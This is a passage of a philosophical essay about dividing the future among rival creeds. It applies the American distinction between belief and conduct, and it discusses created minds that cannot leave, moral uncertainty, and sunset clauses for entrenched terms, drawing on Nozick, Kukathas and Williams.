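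More serious creeds have the same problem. Total utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and the most efficient way to produce it may be to create one particular kind of mind. A condition that happened to forbid that kind of mind might remove most of what they wanted from their share, even though it would leave nearly every other activity open. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists this as one way a future built on compromise could go wrong: "Perhaps the very highest goods just get banned."

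The difference from religion is one of degree. Santeria's followers believe their orishas need sacrifices to survive, so they lose more than a ceremony when sacrifice is banned. But they also have music, healing, divination and community. American courts have mostly dealt with creeds like theirs, which have many separate goods. A rule that protects belief and regulates conduct usually leaves such creeds some of those goods, but it can leave almost nothing to a creed that has only one.

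How much the rule protects also depends on what a creed hopes for. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick distinguished imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern of life, from missionary utopians, who want to persuade everyone, and existential utopians, who are content if their pattern exists somewhere. Freedom to preach matters a great deal to missionaries. Existential utopians who are not allowed to follow their pattern on their own share have lost what they wanted, and imperialists would be unhappy with any division.

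Even so, drafters should keep the distinction between belief and conduct. It prevents them from taking shares from people who have done nothing, and it lets a creed's members argue for repeal. It also keeps the idea behind a practice available in case the drafters were wrong to suppress it.

Anyone borrowing the line between belief and conduct from American law would need to redraw it in one place. A community that can manufacture minds could spread its creed by building a million believers in an afternoon. American law strongly protects having children and teaching them, but courts have never had to decide whether making a convert from raw materials counts as speech. Building a mind uses resources and creates someone who can be hurt, so it should count as conduct, whatever the new mind believes. Persuading existing minds can remain unrestricted.

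When a creed values only one good, we should ask how much of that good a condition leaves it. If the answer is almost nothing, the drafters should have to identify someone the banned conduct would harm. They could not do so for the rule about wire. If they were really worried that the sect would use up something its neighbours needed, they could set a cap. A creed that values each additional paperclip equally keeps half of what it wanted under a cap of one half.

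### Minds that cannot leave

In most free-exercise cases, the disputed practice involves adults who chose it. Children are the main exception, and they at least have doctors and neighbours who may notice if they are harmed. In a divided future, the people at risk may be minds that a community has created inside its own share. These minds could greatly outnumber the holders, and none of them would be present when the drafters bargained. Every party could therefore be satisfied with a division that was very bad for most of the minds in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people pursuing their own interests might create beings with bad lives, such as digital servants, if they benefited from it.

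The strongest reason for conditions stricter than anything in American law is that someone could create a mind to suffer for its maker's values. We tolerate strange practices mainly because people should be able to live by their own values, and such a mind would not be living by its own.

Kukathas's *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) relies on a much lighter protection. Fagan (2006) explains in *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* that Kukathas reduces individuals' basic rights to one, the freedom to associate with others and to leave them. On this view, a community may be however illiberal provided it doesn't stop its members from leaving, and government should be indifferent to what makes a life good.

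Kukathas supports this with the example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, which Norton (2021) retells in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*. The fisherman knows little of the world beyond his village and has hardly any means of evaluating his beliefs. But he is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skill and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that he may have more interest in shielding his view of the world than in having it challenged.

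Brian Barry insisted that the state protect individuals equally even if this damaged their communities, a view Fagan puts at one end of the range of liberal responses to culture. Barry also thought that the right to leave meant little if people lost too much by leaving. A law can stop a group from using a member's livelihood to hold them, though it can't save a lapsed believer from losing the comfort of the sacraments. Fagan calls it "nonsense" to suppose that legal protection alone preserves a person's ability to leave. People also need the means to start again and somewhere that will accept them, and some women in particular have neither.

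Barry and Fagan's argument is the better one even for human beings, and it is much stronger for created minds. Such a mind might run only on its maker's computers, might never learn that anywhere else exists, and could be erased before it asked to leave. Kukathas's Federation offers it little help. Communities there may hold people against their will and block broadcasts from outside, and outsiders promise only not to send back those who escape, which does not help a mind that cannot reach the border.

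The fisherman's case doesn't help a defender of A's rites, because he is content and A's victims are in pain. It is more relevant to minds designed to enjoy serving. Nozick came across this problem in the thought experiment behind his framework for utopia, reprinted in Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009). In it, you can imagine any world you like, with any inhabitants, but each rational inhabitant has the same right to imagine a better world and move there. The worlds that last will be those that nobody wants to leave, and no world can exploit its members because other worlds compete for them.

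Nozick saw that you could imagine people whose greatest wish was to be your slaves, and they would never leave. He closed this loophole by ruling that nobody may design a world knowing it follows from the design that its inhabitants will want to live there above all else.

Nozick used this decree to tidy up a thought experiment. The first difference he listed between that experiment and the actual world was that we cannot create whatever people we wish. Much of that difference would disappear in a society that could build minds to order, and his decree could become a real conduct condition that forbids holders from designing minds to prefer serving their maker.

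A rule about instilling desires without consent would be hard to draft because parents and teachers also instil desires, as Kukathas observes, and rarely ask first. One possible test is whether the maker profits from the desire, but many parents have also hoped to benefit, for example from a child who would want to run the farm.

Nozick gave a central authority the job of protecting the right to leave a community. He thought children must somehow learn what other lives are possible, even if their community would rather they did not. He admitted he had no full answer for people who leave debts or family duties behind.

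Created minds also need somewhere to go if they leave. Suppose a community has 1,000 units of computing capacity and each mind needs one unit. If the community must reserve a place elsewhere for every mind it creates, it can create only 500. If it reserves one place for every ten minds, it can create 909, but the places will run out if life there is bad enough that more than a tenth of the minds want to leave.

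A right to leave can supplement a ban on making minds suffer, but it can't replace one, because the suffering happens before anyone leaves. However, every community with children creates minds, so a council that disliked a creed could use concern for the children as a pretext for inspecting every home. Limiting outside intervention to severe suffering and captivity would make that harder.

### Whose account of harm

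Waite took it as settled that polygamy was harmful, partly because Europeans had always found it "odious". A rule against suffering also rests on disputed assumptions, though it seems far less parochial. It assumes that suffering is bad whatever its purpose, which A denies. It also assumes that only beings who feel can be wronged, but many people believe that forests, embryos, the dead or God can be wronged too. American legislatures settle such questions by majority vote, and judges usually accept the result as a legitimate aim, but claimants dividing the future have no shared legislature whose votes they already accept.

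A rule can be right without being neutral, and the drafters have to act on some account of harm. They should also consider how likely they are to be mistaken. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) gives two reasons for thinking that a society like ours is probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it.

Nearly every past society did something monstrous that many of its members sincerely approved of. The Romans thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they owned slaves and crucified people. We are very unlikely to be the first generation to get everything right.

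Williams also argues that if we are 95 percent sure about each of 15 independent moral questions, the chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent. If the judgments weren't independent and all rested on one assumption, such as a theory of which beings are conscious, they might all be right or all be wrong. The chance of any error would then be only 5 percent, but an error would affect all 15. Williams thinks the real risk is higher than he calculated, because many possible mistakes are opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, and we can't be making both.

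In a division, drafters can be wrong to permit a practice as well as wrong to ban one, so the arithmetic does not favour banning less as clearly as it first seems to. Suppose they consider 20 practices, ban 5 and allow 15, and are 95 percent sure of each decision. Again assuming the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one ban is wrong is about 23 percent, and the chance that at least one permission is wrong is about 54 percent. Some disputes have "no morally-safe option", as Williams says of foreign wars, where a country may be shedding blood without justification if it fights, or abandoning oppressed people to tyrants if it stays out.

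Attaching a condition to every share makes the whole future depend on one judgment. If that judgment is wrong, the good that the condition forbids will exist nowhere. Without the condition, each community decides for itself, so a single mistake does less damage and a rare good is more likely to survive somewhere. But rare evils also become more likely to occur somewhere. If 100 communities each had an independent 5 percent chance of adopting some atrocious practice, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99 percent.

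The drafters could try weighing the two errors. Let p be the probability that a practice has victims, V the harm to them if it does, and C the creed's loss from a ban. Ignoring everything else, and counting C only if the practice turns out to be harmless, a ban does less expected damage when

pV > (1 − p)C

If V is ten times C, a ban is worthwhile once p exceeds one in eleven. That supports acting well before anyone is certain that a created mind can suffer. But the disagreement remains, because a believer who expects damnation will put C far higher than the drafters do.

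Drafters also have to decide which possible harms to guard against. Williams mentions the possibility that each human brain contains a second, subordinate consciousness that takes orders from the first, in which case America holds some 300 million unnoticed slaves. Drafters who acted on every possibility of that kind could forbid ordinary human life, but if they ignored all of them, they could miss the victims they most needed to find. Any threshold they chose would be a moral judgment, and a creed excluded because of it would be entitled to know what evidence could change the drafters' minds.

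### Terms that outlast their reasons

If the drafters are likely to be wrong about something, it matters a great deal whether their successors can correct it. Americans can repeal a statute and amend their constitution, and the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. Conditions written into an unbreakable contract might have no such remedy.

Williams cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified, as a warning against entrenchment. It would have denied the federal government any power to abolish slavery and prevented later amendments on the subject. Its supporters hoped to avert the Civil War. Williams thinks that even defenders of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong, and that a disastrous war was better than locking the country into such a policy for good. The drafters of a division would also be tempted to entrench terms for the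 sake of peace, since keeping peace among rival creeds is much of a division's purpose.

Williams makes a similar complaint about Prohibition. Congress could have proposed an amendment giving itself the power to control alcohol. Instead, it wrote the ban itself into the constitution, so that later legislators, who would know from experience how the ban had worked, would need a supermajority to end it. Williams recommends sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it.

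The case against reopening the terms is stronger for a division of the future than for a country. A creed could accept a condition it meant to break, spend a thousand years gaining strength, and demand the condition's removal at the next review. Its neighbours would foresee this and try to keep it weak. If communities voted by population, each would have a reason to create as many voters as it could. Small creeds may have more to fear from a review than large ones, because a majority could also use it to add conditions.

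Design could address some of these problems. Votes could be allocated by original share, so that nobody would gain influence by increasing their numbers. A condition that protects identifiable victims could continue until a review ended it, while one that protects no identifiable victims could expire unless a review renewed it. A harmless creed would then regain its freedom without having to win a vote, and A could not restore its rites by blocking a renewal.

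Reviews have to be open to moral argument as well as new evidence, even though a creed that wants to torture will have moral arguments too. A stricter rule, which allowed reopening only on new evidence such as proof that insects do or don't suffer, would stop a creed from exploiting mere changes in power. But it would also have protected slavery, because most of what abolitionists needed to know about slaves was already plain to anyone who looked. People had to care more, and under such a rule that change would not have been grounds for reopening.

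Nozick would have left the details of his framework open to revision but made its voluntary character permanent. He even accepted that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Kukathas is prepared to tolerate communities that keep slaves, but he suggests that a contract of slavery should have no force, because a person cannot give up the right to stop performing it and would owe at most compensation. His view on this point suits a division of the future better, because someone who signs away their freedom for a million years is deciding for a later self who may be almost a stranger.

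A right to revise the terms is also of little use if no resources remain to correct past wrongs. Williams argues that societies should save for moral emergencies as they stockpile for military ones, since ending a great wrong usually requires rebuilding institutions and compensating victims. The drafters could leave, say, a tenth of the galaxies unassigned as such a reserve. They would then have to decide who guards it, and every community would have a motive to claim that it had been wronged.
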